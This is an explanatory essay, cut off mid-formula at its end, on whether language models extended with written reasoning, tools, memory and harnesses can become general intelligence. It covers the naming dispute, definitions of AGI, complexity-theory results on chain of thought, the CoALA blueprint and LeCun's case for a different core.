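# Extending language models into general intelligence, and the dispute over when a system stops being a language model

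## What "language model" covers, and what gets added to one

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network that its developers first train only to predict the next token of a text, where a token is a word or a piece of one. To build products such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, companies train such a network further and then put it inside ordinary software that can search the web for it, keep notes, or run the code it writes.

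Some researchers expect that a language model with enough such extensions will reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a system as capable as humans across most cognitive tasks. Others think AGI needs a different core (the component that does most of the learning and problem solving). Still others hold that the best current systems are no longer language models. These positions are hard to compare when people use "language model" to cover different things. Here, "language model" means the trained network alone, and "system" means the network together with whatever surrounds it.

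### From next-token prediction to a working system

In pretraining, the network takes in a stretch of text and gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The training program then adjusts the weights, the billions of numbers inside the network, to make the token that did come next a little more probable. In symbols, it minimises $-\sum_t \log p(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$ over an enormous collection of text. To write something, the system picks a token using the network's probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the network again. Each run takes roughly the same amount of computation, whether the next token is the end of a cliché or a digit in a hard sum.

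A network with only this training continues text. Given a question, it may answer, or it may write more questions, because exam papers list questions one after another. Developers correct this with instruction tuning, which trains the network on requests paired with good answers. The simplest form of instruction tuning keeps the same objective and changes only the text the network learns to predict.

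Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks does change the objective. The network attempts a problem many times, a program checks each attempt, for example by comparing a number with the correct answer or running code against its tests, and training makes the tokens of the successful attempts more probable. The network learns to produce whatever text passes the check, even if it doesn't resemble anything a person wrote. This gives people who define a language model by its training objective a reason to stop using the term for the network, but not people who define it by its inputs and outputs.

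A chain of thought is intermediate text that the model writes before its answer. The network runs again for each extra token and can read what it has already written, so the text works as scratch paper. A user can ask a model to write a chain of thought. A reasoning model is a language model whose developers have used reinforcement learning to make it write long chains of thought unprompted.

To use a tool, the network writes a request in an agreed format, an outside program carries it out, and the result goes into the text the network reads next. Stored memory works in a similar way. *Queueing, Predictions, and LLMs* (2025) describes the usual arrangement, retrieval-augmented generation, in which a retriever finds material relevant to a request and adds it to the input. The harness, which many writers call a "scaffold", is the ordinary program that does this fetching and pasting, calls the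 model, and decides what stays in the model's context, the text it can see at one time.

A harness can also call several models, or one model several times in different roles. *Optimizing Model Selection for Compound AI Systems* (2025) treats this as a graph in which each node is a model call and each arrow carries one call's output to the next. Its two examples are self-refine, in which the system drafts, criticises and rewrites an answer, and multi-agent debate, in which several calls produce separate answers and then respond to one another's.

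| Extension | Changes the weights? | Changes computation at run time? | Changes the surrounding program? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction tuning | Yes | Hardly | No |
| Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks | Yes | Often, because answers grow longer | No; the checker works during training |
| Chain of thought | Not if a prompt asks for it; yes in a reasoning model | Yes, more runs of the network | No |
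| Tools | Not in themselves, though developers often train for tool use | Yes, partly outside the network | Yes |
| Stored memory | Not when it consists of saved text | Yes, more text to read | Yes |
| Harness | No | Yes, it decides when and how often the network runs | It is that program |
| Several models together | No | Yes, more calls | Yes |

### One multiplication, answered three ways

Suppose the bare network is first asked to multiply 48,317 by 90,264 with no room for working. It has to write the answer, 4,361,285,688, from the left, a digit or a small group of digits at a time. The leading 4 is easy, since 48 thousand times 90 thousand is 4.32 billion. The final 8 is also easy, because 7 × 4 ends in 8. The middle digits are harder. The ten-thousands digit depends on five separate products (63, 0, 6, 48 and 16, which sum to 133) and on a carry of 5 from the columns to the right. The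 total is 138, so the digit is 8 and 13 carries to the left. The network has to compute all of this before it writes the digit, without writing down any intermediate results.

Experiments show the expected pattern. In *Language Models are Symbolic Learners in Arithmetic* (2024), two small open models, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B, multiplied numbers of three to five digits. Accuracy was high at both ends of the answer and low in the middle, where it fell further as the numbers got longer. In *Language Models Do Hard Arithmetic Tasks Easily* (2024), two Llama 2 models gave the first digit of 592 × 392 correctly and with confidence, although according to the paper they probably did so without running a multiplication algorithm.

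*Positional Description Matters for Transformers Arithmetic* (2023) reports that a bare network can multiply large numbers directly with the right data and training, although GPT-4 struggled to do so. The choice of data mattered a lot. One training set of 300,000 products included about 8,000 one-digit multiplications, though only 100 distinct ones exist, and less than 0.0002% of the possible five-digit ones. The model trained on it did well on one- and two-digit numbers and very poorly on large ones.

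If the bare network gets our product right, the weights alone produced the answer. They did so by some mixture of recall and calculation, but we can't tell from the answer how much of each.

If the network can write out its steps, it can put down 193,268 (for × 4), 2,899,020 (× 60), 9,663,400 (× 200) and 4,348,530,000 (× 90,000), and then add them. *Large Language Models and Algorithm Execution* (2026) divides the work further, into multiplying single digits, adding the carry, extracting a digit from a given position and joining a digit on at the left. The researchers train a model on these subtasks one after another until it can write out the whole procedure. Each step is small enough for the network to manage, and the text it has written holds the intermediate results.

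A model can still make mistakes in its written steps. *Making LLMs Say What They Think* (2026) includes an attempt at 62 × 79 by Qwen3-8B, a small open model from Alibaba. The model gets both partial products right, 558 and 4,340, but adds them to 4,858. After a round of reinforcement learning, it gets the correct sum, 4,898. One example proves little about the method's general value, but it illustrates the difference between letting a model write out its steps, which it did both times, and changing its weights, which the training did. People often confuse the two.

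In this case the network still solved the problem, since nothing else did any arithmetic, but it took many runs, with its own notes as input. The line between this and answering without written steps isn't fixed, because a procedure that one model writes out can be stored in another model's weights. *From Explicit CoT to Implicit CoT* (2024) describes a training method that moves the written steps into the weights by stages, until the network gives the product directly. The method worked well enough on four- and five-digit multiplication for the researchers to go on to seven and nine digits. Each test used numbers of one fixed length, so these models are narrow specialists.

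The last way is to call a calculator. The network writes something like `48317*90264`, the harness passes it on, the calculator returns ten digits, and the network copies them into its reply. The calculator does the multiplication. The network recognizes that the request calls for multiplication and that a tool is available, and it copies twenty digits correctly. That is a small contribution for this question, but if the two numbers were somewhere in a page of shipping records, finding them and deciding to multiply would be most of the job.

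So "the AI multiplied two five-digit numbers" is true of all three systems, but each did something different to get the answer. The difference hardly matters to a user who wants the product, but it matters to anyone inferring what language models can learn, because the calculator's answer is evidence about tool use and almost no evidence about multiplication.

### No settled name

The people who build and study these systems have no agreed name for them. In December 2025, Cole Wyeth complained on the forum LessWrong that there was no good name for what AI companies are building, and that choosing among inadequate terms slowed his writing and even his reasoning. "Frontier model" excludes less advanced models, "transformer" refers to only one of several network designs, and "reasoning model" is a better fit for a system that solves mathematics problems than for one that books flights.

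A follow-up post, *A name for the things that AI companies are building*, proposed the term "neuro-scaffold". The neural core is a generative model that maps prompts to responses, and the scaffold is software that turns those responses into new prompts without waiting for a person. A plain chatbot does not qualify, because its output goes only to a user. In the replies, one reader disliked "scaffold" because it suggests something temporary, and others knew it as a "harness". Another reader wanted to ban "model" for neural networks in almost all contexts, accepted "language model" only for the network without its fine-tuning and scaffolding, and predicted that "neuro-scaffold" would not catch on.

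Academic writers have more often used the term "compound AI systems". *From Standalone LLMs to Integrated Intelligence* (2025) traces it to a 2024 post from the Berkeley Artificial Intelligence Research lab, in which Matei Zaharia and colleagues argued that better results were coming increasingly from combinations of components and less from single models. The survey represents such a system as a function f(L, C, D) of the language models, the added components and the design that connects them. It explicitly excludes pretraining and fine-tuning, which refine the model without connecting it to anything else. Under this definition, our multiplication example is a compound system only when the network uses a calculator.

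The rule is awkward to apply to models that write out their steps. The survey counts prompt engineering among the possible components, so a model prompted to write its steps could qualify, but a model trained to write the same steps would not. *Compound AI Systems Optimization* (2025) also lists "multi-agent systems", "language model pipelines" and "language model programs" as names that researchers use more or less interchangeably with "compound AI systems".

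That second survey also points to a less subjective, technical boundary. Every operation inside a single network is differentiable, so a training program can trace an error back through all the layers and correct the weights together. It can't trace an error through a search engine or a calculator this way, so developers have to improve the combined system by other methods. This distinguishes changing a network from building something around it, but doesn't settle what to call the result.

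### Two definitions of AGI

Most definitions of AGI don't specify which kind of system counts. OpenAI's 2018 charter defines it as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This definition requires autonomy and a level of performance, but it doesn't specify whether the system is one network or a thousand, whether its developers trained it on text, or how much of the work its tools do. Sending every multiplication to a calculator would not count against a system, just as it does not count against an accountant. heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) reports that a new statement of principles from the company focuses less on a future AGI and more on the present.

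A scheme for classifying AI systems may deliberately leave out how they are built. Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?* describes a 2023 proposal from Google DeepMind that grades systems from "No AI" to "Superhuman". Meredith Ringel Morris, the proposal's lead author, said the group chose to focus on what a system can do and leave aside how it does it, though she granted that the "how" raises important scientific questions.

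The other definition, from *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025), is based on abilities. A system counts as an AGI if it can match or exceed "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". The paper scores systems on ten broad abilities from a leading theory of human intelligence, including reasoning, working memory and long-term memory storage, each weighted at 10%. GPT-4 (2023) scored 27% and GPT-5 (2025) scored 57%, with both scoring zero for long-term memory storage.

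This definition also contains no general rule about architecture, but its testing notes specify what counts as part of the system for each test. Arithmetic on numbers of up to five digits, which includes our multiplication, is marked "Tools disabled", so the calculator's answer would earn no credit. For current affairs, testers may leave search on. Memory tests take place in a new session, some of them after 48 hours' worth of other experience, with external tools such as internet search switched off.

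The notes don't specify where "external" begins. If a harness keeps a file of notes and shows it to the network every morning, the file could count as a tool or as part of the system's memory. Hendrycks and colleagues mention a module that continually adjusts the weights as one form that real long-term memory might take, which suggests that the file would not satisfy them. But they don't require such a module, and a system's score could change considerably depending on how the file is classified. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out that the definition also leaves out autonomous agency without stating whether it is enough for a system to perform when prompted. Under OpenAI's wording, that would not be enough, because it requires autonomy.

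### What people mean by "it is no longer an LLM"

Suppose a critic says that language models cannot multiply five-digit numbers, and somebody then shows a system that does so with a calculator. The critic replies, "That is no longer an LLM." This reply is fair if the critic had said beforehand that the claim was about the network alone. If the critic drew that line only after seeing the answer, the reply makes the claim less falsifiable, meaning that fewer observations could contradict it.

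The same words can also be a complaint that a proponent has credited the network with a tool's work. The proponent cites a correct product as proof that bigger networks have learned arithmetic, and the critic answers that a calculator did the multiplication. Hendrycks and colleagues, who include Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of language models, make a version of this complaint under the name "capability contortions". They say developers use very long contexts to make up for missing long-term storage, and search to make up for unreliable recall, and that these workarounds hide the weaknesses. Here the critic is disputing an inference rather than rescuing a failed prediction, and anyone can check the inference by removing the tool and rerunning the test. How much the result matters is a separate question, since people also keep diaries and look things up, and a system that worked through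 notes and searches would qualify as general intelligence under OpenAI's charter on the same terms as any other.

An engineer who says "it is no longer an LLM" may mean only that the product now contains a loop, a file store and a set of tools. The term "neuro-scaffold" was proposed for this neutral sense, to refer to software design and "not capabilities or essence". Its proposer wanted people to be able to settle disputes over the word, more or less, by inspecting the code. When someone says the same of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, or o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, the wording alone doesn't show whether they mean it in this sense or another. It helps to ask whether the speaker would also have excused the language model from blame if the same system had failed.

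## The case that a language model can be extended into general intelligence

In 2016 the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano wrote about "prosaic AGI", a system that could replicate human behaviour without any fundamentally new idea about how intelligence works. He thought a large neural network might reproduce the fast judgements people make without stopping to think. Coupling it to simple mechanisms such as attention and short- and long-term memory might then produce a human-level design. Christiano put the chance that people would build prosaic AGI at more than 10%. He knew of no convincing argument against it, and over the previous thirty years learning algorithms with plenty of data and computation had done surprisingly well compared with methods that required their designers to understand thinking.

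Nobody had built a large language model in today's sense when Christiano wrote this, and his network could have been of some other kind. People who make the case now put a language model in its place. The argument then has four premises:

1. A language model already has broad knowledge and fast judgement.
2. We can list the human faculties that it lacks.
3. Engineers can add each of those faculties.
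4. A system with all of them would be generally intelligent.

Readers on LessWrong noticed in 2025 that the meaning of "prosaic" shifts over time. A technique stops being new once everybody uses it, so the class of prosaic systems keeps growing. A proponent could therefore wait for a breakthrough and then call it prosaic. One reader half-jokingly proposed putting a date on the term, which would make the claim definite, for example that the techniques known in December 2025 are enough for general intelligence.

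### A blueprint from older AI research

*Cognitive Architectures for Language Agents* (Sumers, Yao and colleagues, 2023) sets out CoALA, the best-known plan for adding the missing faculties. A cognitive architecture is a design for a whole mind. It specifies the kinds of memory the system has, how perception reaches them and how the system decides what to do. Psychologists and AI researchers have built hundreds. Soar, a standard example, stores its know-how as rules of the form "if this condition holds, take this action". On every cycle, it compares the rules with its current situation and applies the one that fits best.

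Cognitive architectures such as Soar lost ground in AI because people had to write many rules in advance, and the rules worked only in settings that could be described in logical terms. Sumers and colleagues argue that a language model helps with both problems, because it accepts any text and pretraining has already given it something like rules. It assigns a probability to each possible continuation of a text, much as Soar ranks the actions open to it. But nobody can read the language model's rules, which are spread over billions of weights.

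A language model keeps nothing from one call to the next, so CoALA places it in a program with several kinds of memory. In one of the paper's examples, a shopping assistant, working memory holds what matters at the moment, such as the customer's request and anything the system has just looked up. The program builds each prompt from part of this memory. Episodic memory records events, here the customer's earlier purchases and conversations. Semantic memory holds facts, here the catalogue. Procedural memory is know-how, stored in the network's weights and the program's code. The designer has to supply the know-how at the start, while episodic and semantic memory can begin empty. Sumers and colleagues would let the assistant write to its episodic memory but only read the catalogue and its own code.

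Suppose the customer wants shoes like the last pair, but warmer. The system retrieves the earlier purchase and searches the catalogue, and the network *proposes* a few pairs. The system then *evaluates* them, with the network or a fixed rule, and *selects* one or goes back for more proposals. It *executes* the choice by showing the shoes to the customer, whose reply enters working memory, and the cycle starts again. Sometimes the chosen action is internal, such as saving a note that this customer has wide feet. CoALA counts any writing to long-term memory as learning, whether the system saves a note, adds code or fine-tunes the weights. Most agents in 2023 had only a small part of this loop, proposing one action and taking it.

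The blueprint also sets the boundary between a system and its environment, which Hendrycks and colleagues' definition of AGI left open, mainly by control. Wikipedia is part of the environment because strangers can edit it at any time, but a private copy that only the agent can change is part of the agent's memory. By this rule, a file of notes that the harness keeps for the network is part of the system.

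CoALA names faculties better than it specifies them. *The Missing Knowledge Layer in Cognitive Architectures for AI Agents* (2026) calls it the standard reference for agent memory but notes that it doesn't give facts and experiences separate rules for updating or forgetting. A fact about a training method should stand until better evidence replaces it, while the memory that a user corrected the agent yesterday should fade unless it turns into a habit. Soar has a procedure called chunking, which turns the solution to a problem into a new rule. According to *Towards Open Complex Human-AI Agents Collaboration Systems for Problem Solving* (2025), CoALA can save skills and facts but prescribes no formal equivalent of chunking. A developer could therefore add one searchable database and claim to have supplied two kinds of memory, and nothing in CoALA would rule that out.

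### Listing what is missing

Seth Herd, who has spent about twenty years studying how the brain directs its own thinking, considered the faculties one at a time in *Capabilities and alignment of LLM cognitive architectures* (2023). AutoGPT, a program that lets a language model work towards a goal in a loop, was new at the time. Herd compares a language model on its own to a person who handles language superbly and without effort but has no goals, episodic memory, senses or executive function (the ability to manage one's own thinking). *Language model cognitive architecture*, a LessWrong reference page that Herd last edited in 2024, describes the model as a "cognitive engine" that does much of the work, while other components supply what it lacks.

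Herd observes that in an ordinary chat the user supplies the executive function by choosing a goal, judging the reply and rewording the request if necessary. AutoGPT automates this role. The model splits the goal into subgoals and acts on one, and the program then calls the same model again to judge whether the action succeeded. AutoGPT often got stuck in loops, and Herd's first suggestion was to ask the model whether the recent past seemed repetitive. For episodic memory, the program searches text files saved at earlier steps and pastes the closest matches into the context. For senses and actions, it calls other software, including models that handle images.

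Herd's list also included decision-making. A person unsure about crossing a rickety bridge can stop, imagine what might happen and recall similar bridges. Herd wrote that a language model alone must make such a decision in a single pass through the network. He sketched a program that would keep the model thinking until its estimates of reward and risk were good enough or time ran out. Developers later achieved much of this by training reasoning models instead. That supports the premise that engineers can add the missing faculties, although Herd had expected to build this one around the model rather than train it into the weights. He had cautioned that the continued development of large models might overtake his whole approach.

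A list like Herd's comes from the study of people, so it is a sensible place to start but may be incomplete. Psychologists can more easily name a faculty that some people have lost, such as executive function in patients with damage to the prefrontal cortex. They might have no name for an ability that everyone has and that no injury removes without affecting others, so the list could omit it.

### What written steps and memory add in theory

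Another part of the case is a mathematical response to the worry that a network doing a fixed amount of work per token can't carry out a long calculation, however well its developers train it.

The worry is justified when the network has to answer immediately. Nearly all language models are transformers, which pass their input through a fixed number of layers. Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026), in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*, explain why researchers compare these layers to the stages of a parallel circuit. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, summarise earlier proofs that a transformer answering immediately can solve only problems in a class known as $\mathsf{TC}^0$. These are the problems that circuits of simple logic gates can solve when the number of gates may grow with the input but the longest path from input to output,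 called the depth, stays fixed. Such a circuit can perform many operations in parallel, but its fixed depth limits how many it can perform in sequence.

Writing out steps changes this, because each new token sends the calculation through all the layers again. Let $n$ be the length of the input and $t(n)$ the number of tokens the network writes before it answers. Merrill and Sabharwal prove that

$$\mathsf{TIME}(t(n)) \subseteq \mathsf{CoT}(t(n)) \subseteq \mathsf{SPACE}(t(n)+\log n)$$

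Here $\mathsf{CoT}(t(n))$ is the set of problems that some transformer can solve with $t(n)$ written tokens. The left-hand side means that whatever a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, does in $t(n)$ steps, some transformer can do with about as many tokens. The right-hand side means that the tokens never give the transformer more power than a Turing machine with roughly $t(n)+\log n$ cells of memory. The consequences depend on how the number of steps grows.

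| Steps written before the answer | What transformers can then solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in $\mathsf{TC}^0$ |
| Proportional to $\log n$ | At most the problems a computer can solve with memory proportional to $\log n$ |
| Proportional to $n$ | Everything a finite-state machine can do, and some more |
| Polynomial in $n$ | Exactly the problems an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time |

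A very short chain of thought therefore adds little, and Merrill and Sabharwal found no concrete problem that a logarithmic number of steps would help solve. The positive results also assume idealised attention and a slight change to the step that rescales numbers between layers. Another proof, by Li and colleagues, needs less numerical precision. *Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (2026) summarises it as showing that written steps let a transformer with a constant number of layers solve serial problems that would otherwise need proportionally more layers.

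A small case shows where the gain comes from. Put five books, A to E, on a shelf and follow five instructions: swap the first two books; move the last one to the front; swap the second and the fifth; swap the first and the third; reverse the whole row. Each instruction is a permutation, a rearrangement of the books, and the task is to find the order they end up in. With written steps it goes like this:

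ABCDE → BACDE → EBACD → EDACB → ADECB → BCEDA

The network needs only the previous arrangement and one instruction to write the next arrangement. There are 120 possible arrangements, so a finite-state machine with 120 states can do this. A list of a thousand instructions takes a thousand such steps, and later steps are no harder than earlier ones.

Without written steps, the network has to get from the instructions to BCEDA within its fixed number of layers. If there are more instructions than layers, it can't go through them one at a time. It could instead merge neighbouring instructions in pairs, then merge the results in pairs, and so on, which takes ten rounds for a thousand instructions and twenty for a million. But the number of rounds still grows with the list, while the number of layers is fixed. Theorists believe that no method gets around this limit for five or more books, though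 nobody has proved it. Their belief rests on the conjecture that $\mathsf{TC}^0$ is smaller than $\mathsf{NC}^1$, the class that the book-ordering task belongs to.

This limit applies only if lists can be arbitrarily long, but real models have a maximum input length, and Kolaitis and Sengupta give 256,000 tokens as an example. Eighteen rounds of pairing would handle any list that fits, so a deep enough network could in principle get every list it receives right without writing down intermediate steps. Critics would overstate the $\mathsf{TC}^0$ result if they took it as proof that language models, or even the bare network, can't do serial reasoning.

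External memory removes a different limit, the size of the context. A model that can read only a limited amount of text at a time is equivalent to a very large finite-state machine. Dale Schuurmans showed in 2023 that an existing language model, with its weights unchanged, can simulate a universal Turing machine once it can read from and write to an external memory. The model and memory together are therefore computationally universal, meaning they can run any program, as long as the memory never fills up. Merrill and Sabharwal's construction simulates a Turing machine without external memory, because the chain of thought serves as the memory.

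### Why universality is not enough

These results defeat the objection that an extended language model couldn't, in principle, compute whatever a human mind computes. They don't give much reason to expect that it will, because universality is very common. Sumers and colleagues describe Markov algorithms, which are ordered lists of rules for replacing one string of symbols with another. In their example, three rules divide 11 by 5. The system starts with a star followed by eleven strokes, and repeatedly replaces five strokes after the star with one stroke before it. It ends with two strokes, a star and one stroke, which represents 2 remainder 1. Such rules are also computationally universal, and nobody expects general intelligence from them. A universal device can run any program, but somebody still has to find the program, and in Schuurmans's construction he wrote it himself as a set of prompts.

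A network may also be able to express a computation without being able to learn it. Merrill and Sabharwal prove that suitable weights exist by describing how to construct them, including a special mechanism for looking up earlier results, rather than by training a network. Training on examples may never produce those weights, or may produce others that work on short lists and fail on long ones. In the earlier multiplication example, whether a bare network learned to multiply large numbers depended heavily on its training data.

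Another limitation is that running a large transformer for a polynomial number of steps is probably intractable in practice, as Merrill and Sabharwal themselves say. The theorems therefore allow for the premise that engineers can add each missing faculty, but the evidence for it has to come from systems that people have built and trained.

### Whether the parts will work together

Even if engineers add every faculty on the list, the argument still depends on those faculties combining into general intelligence, which is its least secure premise.

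Some combinations clearly help. Voyager, an agent that plays Minecraft, writes small programs for skills such as making a stone sword and stores the working ones in a library. New programs can call stored ones, so a program for fighting a zombie may call the one for making a sword. Sumers and colleagues report that Voyager explored more of the game, got further in making tools and handled new tasks better than other agents and than versions of itself without the library. They also credit ReAct, a simpler agent, with showing that reasoning helps an agent choose its next action and that the result of the action gives it something to reason about.

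Herd offers a mechanism for this kind of synergy. If an agent fails to order a hairbrush online, memory alone might bring up everything it has stored about hairbrushes. If the agent first identifies the payment page as the part that went wrong, it can retrieve earlier orders from similar websites, which are much more useful. The mechanism is plausible and could be implemented in a few lines of code, but Herd wrote that he didn't know how well AutoGPT's memory worked in practice.

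Faculties can also interfere with each other. Reflexion, another agent that Sumers and colleagues describe, reflects on its failed attempts and saves its conclusions for later ones. One such conclusion is that there is no dishwasher in the kitchen. If the agent had merely overlooked the dishwasher, it would read its false note on the next attempt and not look again, whereas an agent without memory would. In this case, adding a sound memory system to a sound reasoner makes the agent worse, and the remedy is another faculty to check old notes. In 2023 Sumers and colleagues wrote that changing and deleting memories had hardly been studied, and they left the interaction between different kinds of learning for future work.

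Voyager's success in Minecraft is also limited evidence of generality. Sumers and colleagues describe a trade-off in which elaborate decision procedures like Voyager's can fit a particular problem better, while simple ones like ReAct's transfer more easily to other problems. If that holds in general, hand-built additions could keep raising scores in individual domains without producing a system that can cope with a domain nobody prepared it for. An argument for general intelligence needs evidence that a system can cope with such domains, and one ablation in one game can't provide it.

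The most direct argument about this premise took place in the comments on *Real AGI*, a post Herd wrote when OpenAI's o1 was new. He proposed the name "real AGI" for a system with reasoning, reflection, autonomy and learning, and wrote that adding each of these to a language model "seems relatively easy (compared to developing language models)". One commenter disagreed, arguing that the only thing people have ever got to work is optimisation with very little built-in structure, so the connections between subsystems "will have to be learned not hardcoded", and that would be the bottleneck. The commenter thought a single system trained in a somewhat clever way might well reach real AGI first. Another reader mentioned what engineers call "Integration Hell", the difficulty of making separately built components work together, but thought it was predictably solvable.

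Herd had worked on two major projects to join up the parts of a cognitive architecture and agreed that it had been "a nightmare". But he argued that a language model changes the job, because a generally capable component can work out how to use the others and interpret what they return. A supporter added that language models had recently started to control robots with some success, and that models handling both text and images had arrived sooner than sceptics predicted. The sceptic replied that predicting image tokens is still predicting tokens, so the success with images told us little about agency, which he thought needed further insights.

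I think both sides have a point, but they are talking about different kinds of extension. The objection that connections must be learned is strong against a collection of modules that programmers wire together by hand, but much weaker against further training, which is also a kind of extension. Developers can train a language model to use its tools and notes, and the connections are then learned. We don't yet know whether such training produces skills that carry over to unfamiliar work.

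### What proponents say is still missing

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, holds a weaker version of the case than Christiano's. In January 2026 he told Kantrowitz (2026), in *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI’s Next Breakthroughs*, that "maybe we need one or two more big breakthroughs" before AGI. He suggested continual learning, better memory, more efficient context windows, and better long-term reasoning and planning as candidates. He said that scaling up existing ideas might be enough, but that if pushed he would bet against it. He was sure that large foundation models, the class that includes language models, would be part of the final system, but not whether they would be "a key component or the only component".

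Hassabis accepts the language model, or something close to it, as a core, but leans against the "prosaic" part, the idea that known techniques will be enough. Asked whether a system with a lot of hard-coded parts could be AGI, he began with "No", then said it depended on how much was hard-coded, and spoke favorably of hybrid systems, which combine networks with other methods. He wouldn't give up learning, which he considers almost the defining feature of generality.

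It is hard to hold Hassabis to his count of breakthroughs, because the four items on his list may need one new idea or four, and the list varies. Business Standard's *Current AI systems lack consistency, continual learning, says DeepMind CEO* reports that he named consistency, continual learning and long-term planning in New Delhi in February. The Decoder's *Deepmind CEO Hassabis says AGI will hit like ten industrial revolutions* reports that in April he said AGI still required several major advances, again including better memory.

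Consistency doesn't fit the faculty-by-faculty argument very well. Hassabis complains that systems that win gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad can still make mistakes in elementary mathematics when someone words the question in a certain way. An engineer can add a memory store or a planner, but it's hard to imagine what a consistency module would be. If the fault lies in how the network represents knowledge, adding good components around it may hide the fault without fixing it. Further training might fix it, and that would still count as an extension.

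Hassabis also sets a very high standard for success: a system with all the cognitive abilities that people have, including those of Einstein and Mozart. In January he said that current systems were "nowhere near" that kind of invention, and he expected AGI in five to ten years. *从“三到五年”到“两到三年”，哈萨比斯预测通用人工智能将更快出现* (2026), an article from the Chinese news site The Paper (澎湃新闻), reports that by October he was telling the Wall Street Journal two to three years. The article attributes the change partly to work at Isomorphic Labs, his drug-discovery company. Progress there may well be a reason for optimism about AI, but it isn't the same as solving continual learning.

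One commenter in a LessWrong discussion about whether language models will scale to AGI made a much broader version of the case. He counted as "an LLM" the overall system, including surroundings that let the model create and deploy new versions of itself. When the system met an unfamiliar kind of task, it could collect data and fine-tune a variant to do that task better. It could also generate large sets of problems with solutions and pretrain a successor on them, so that the successor would know at once what the previous model had found only by long searching. The commenter agreed that this would be a stilted and expensive way of doing what a better algorithm would do efficiently, but he knew of no argument that should make anyone confident it would fail. He suggested that a very large model might be clumsy and unsuitable for many purposes, yet still be good enough to develop a better AI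 architecture within another year or two.

This definition makes it much easier to believe that engineers can add whatever is missing. The commenter noted that many algorithms usually seen as alternatives to language models can be reduced to such a setup, at an unreasonable but perhaps affordable cost. The disagreement is then mostly about that cost and about whether a system built this way would learn well enough to improve on itself. Under this definition, a language model could also count as the right kind of algorithm by inventing its own replacement, even one that is not a language model. The person he was answering expected language models to plateau before they transformed the world, but didn't rule this out, saying "well, who knows, I guess."

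## The case that a different core is needed

Hassabis expects a large foundation model to be part of the first AGI and is unsure only about what else it will need. Other researchers think the language model is the wrong component to build around. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks and founded Meta's AI research lab, objects to what a language model learns to predict and how it produces output. Steven Byrnes, a safety researcher who studies how the brain learns, objects that a language model stops learning when its training ends. A reply to one of them may not answer the other.

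### LeCun on what text leaves out

In 2022 LeCun and the philosopher Jacob Browning argued in the magazine *Noema* that language carries only a small part of human knowledge. People leave out whatever they expect a listener to know already, such as the fact that a dropped cup falls. A network trained on text alone therefore learns about the world from descriptions written for readers who already understood it.

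LeCun has since given rough numbers for this in talks. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and the optic nerves carry about 20 megabytes a second, which comes to about $1.2 \times 10^{15}$ bytes. The training data for a language model trained on ten trillion tokens, at two bytes each, comes to $2 \times 10^{13}$ bytes. By this estimate, the child has received more than fifty times as much data.

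Bytes are a poor measure of what a learner can use, though. One video frame is nearly identical to the next, and children born blind learn to reason with far less input. LeCun replies that redundancy is helpful, because a learner can only discover what is regular. That's reasonable, but it means the kind of data matters much more than the factor of fifty. Many developers already train their models on images and video as well as text, so an objection to text alone doesn't apply to those models.

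Yann LeCun's 2022 position paper, *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, also objects to making a model predict every detail of what comes next. Suppose a system watches a car approach a fork in a tree-lined road. Nobody can predict how every leaf will move, and a model that has to generate the next frame in detail spends much of its capacity on leaves. LeCun would have the system predict an abstract description of what comes next, which can omit the leaves.

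He calls the design a joint embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. One network turns the present scene $x$ into a representation $s_x$, and another turns the later scene $y$ into $s_y$. A predictor then tries to get from the first to the second, with the help of a variable $z$ for whatever the present doesn't settle, here whether the car goes left or right. The mismatch is

$$E(x,y)=\min_z D\big(s_y,\ \mathrm{Pred}(s_x,z)\big)$$

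where $D$ measures distance. Training makes $E$ small for scenes that really follow one another. There is an easy way to cheat, which is to give every scene the same representation, so that the prediction is always perfect and always useless. The training therefore needs a second ingredient that keeps the representations informative.

A world model predicts the next state from the current state and a possible action. LeCun's system uses one to plan. It tries out sequences of actions in the model, scores the predicted states with a cost module, and looks for the sequence with the lowest total score. Part of the cost module is fixed by the designers and part is learned. The system then carries out the first action, observes the result and plans again. A language model can also weigh alternatives in its chain of thought, but nothing requires it to, and the alternatives are more text.

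Meta's researchers have built part of this. *V-JEPA 2* (Assran, Bardes and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that learned from more than a million hours of internet video. The researchers then used less than 62 hours of robot video to train a version that takes actions into account. Given a picture of the goal, this version planned movements that let robot arms pick up objects and put them down in two laboratories that had supplied none of its training data. This is good evidence that watching can replace much of the practice a robot would otherwise need. However, moving objects on a table is a long way from general intelligence, and the experiment doesn't rule out that a network containing a language model could learn the same thing.

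*V-JEPA 2* also shows one way the alternative can include a language model. The researchers connected their video network to one to answer questions about videos, and the combined system did very well for its size. The language model takes in a question and puts the answer into words, while the video network interprets the scene. LeCun's 2022 diagram has modules for perception, the world model, cost, short-term memory, action and overall configuration, but none for language. A language model could serve as an interface to such a system without being its core.

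Some researchers think that even video is not enough. The chapter on embodied AI in *Future of AI Research*, a panel report by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI, 2025), argues that an agent that only observes, through text or video, cannot learn to decide and act for itself. Such an agent typically picks up correlations, while an agent that acts can test what causes what. The chapter grants that a body is sufficient for learning causes "but not strictly necessary". It also reports good work on using language models to write plans for robots, and raises the question of whether existing language and vision models could improve embodied systems, so it leaves the choice of core open.

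### The compounding-error argument

LeCun's best-known argument against language models concerns how they write. A language model commits itself to one token at a time. Let $e$ be the probability that any given token takes the answer outside the set of correct answers. If each token carries the same risk, and an answer that has gone wrong stays wrong, then an answer of $n$ tokens is correct with probability

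$$P(\text{correct}) = (1-e)^n$$

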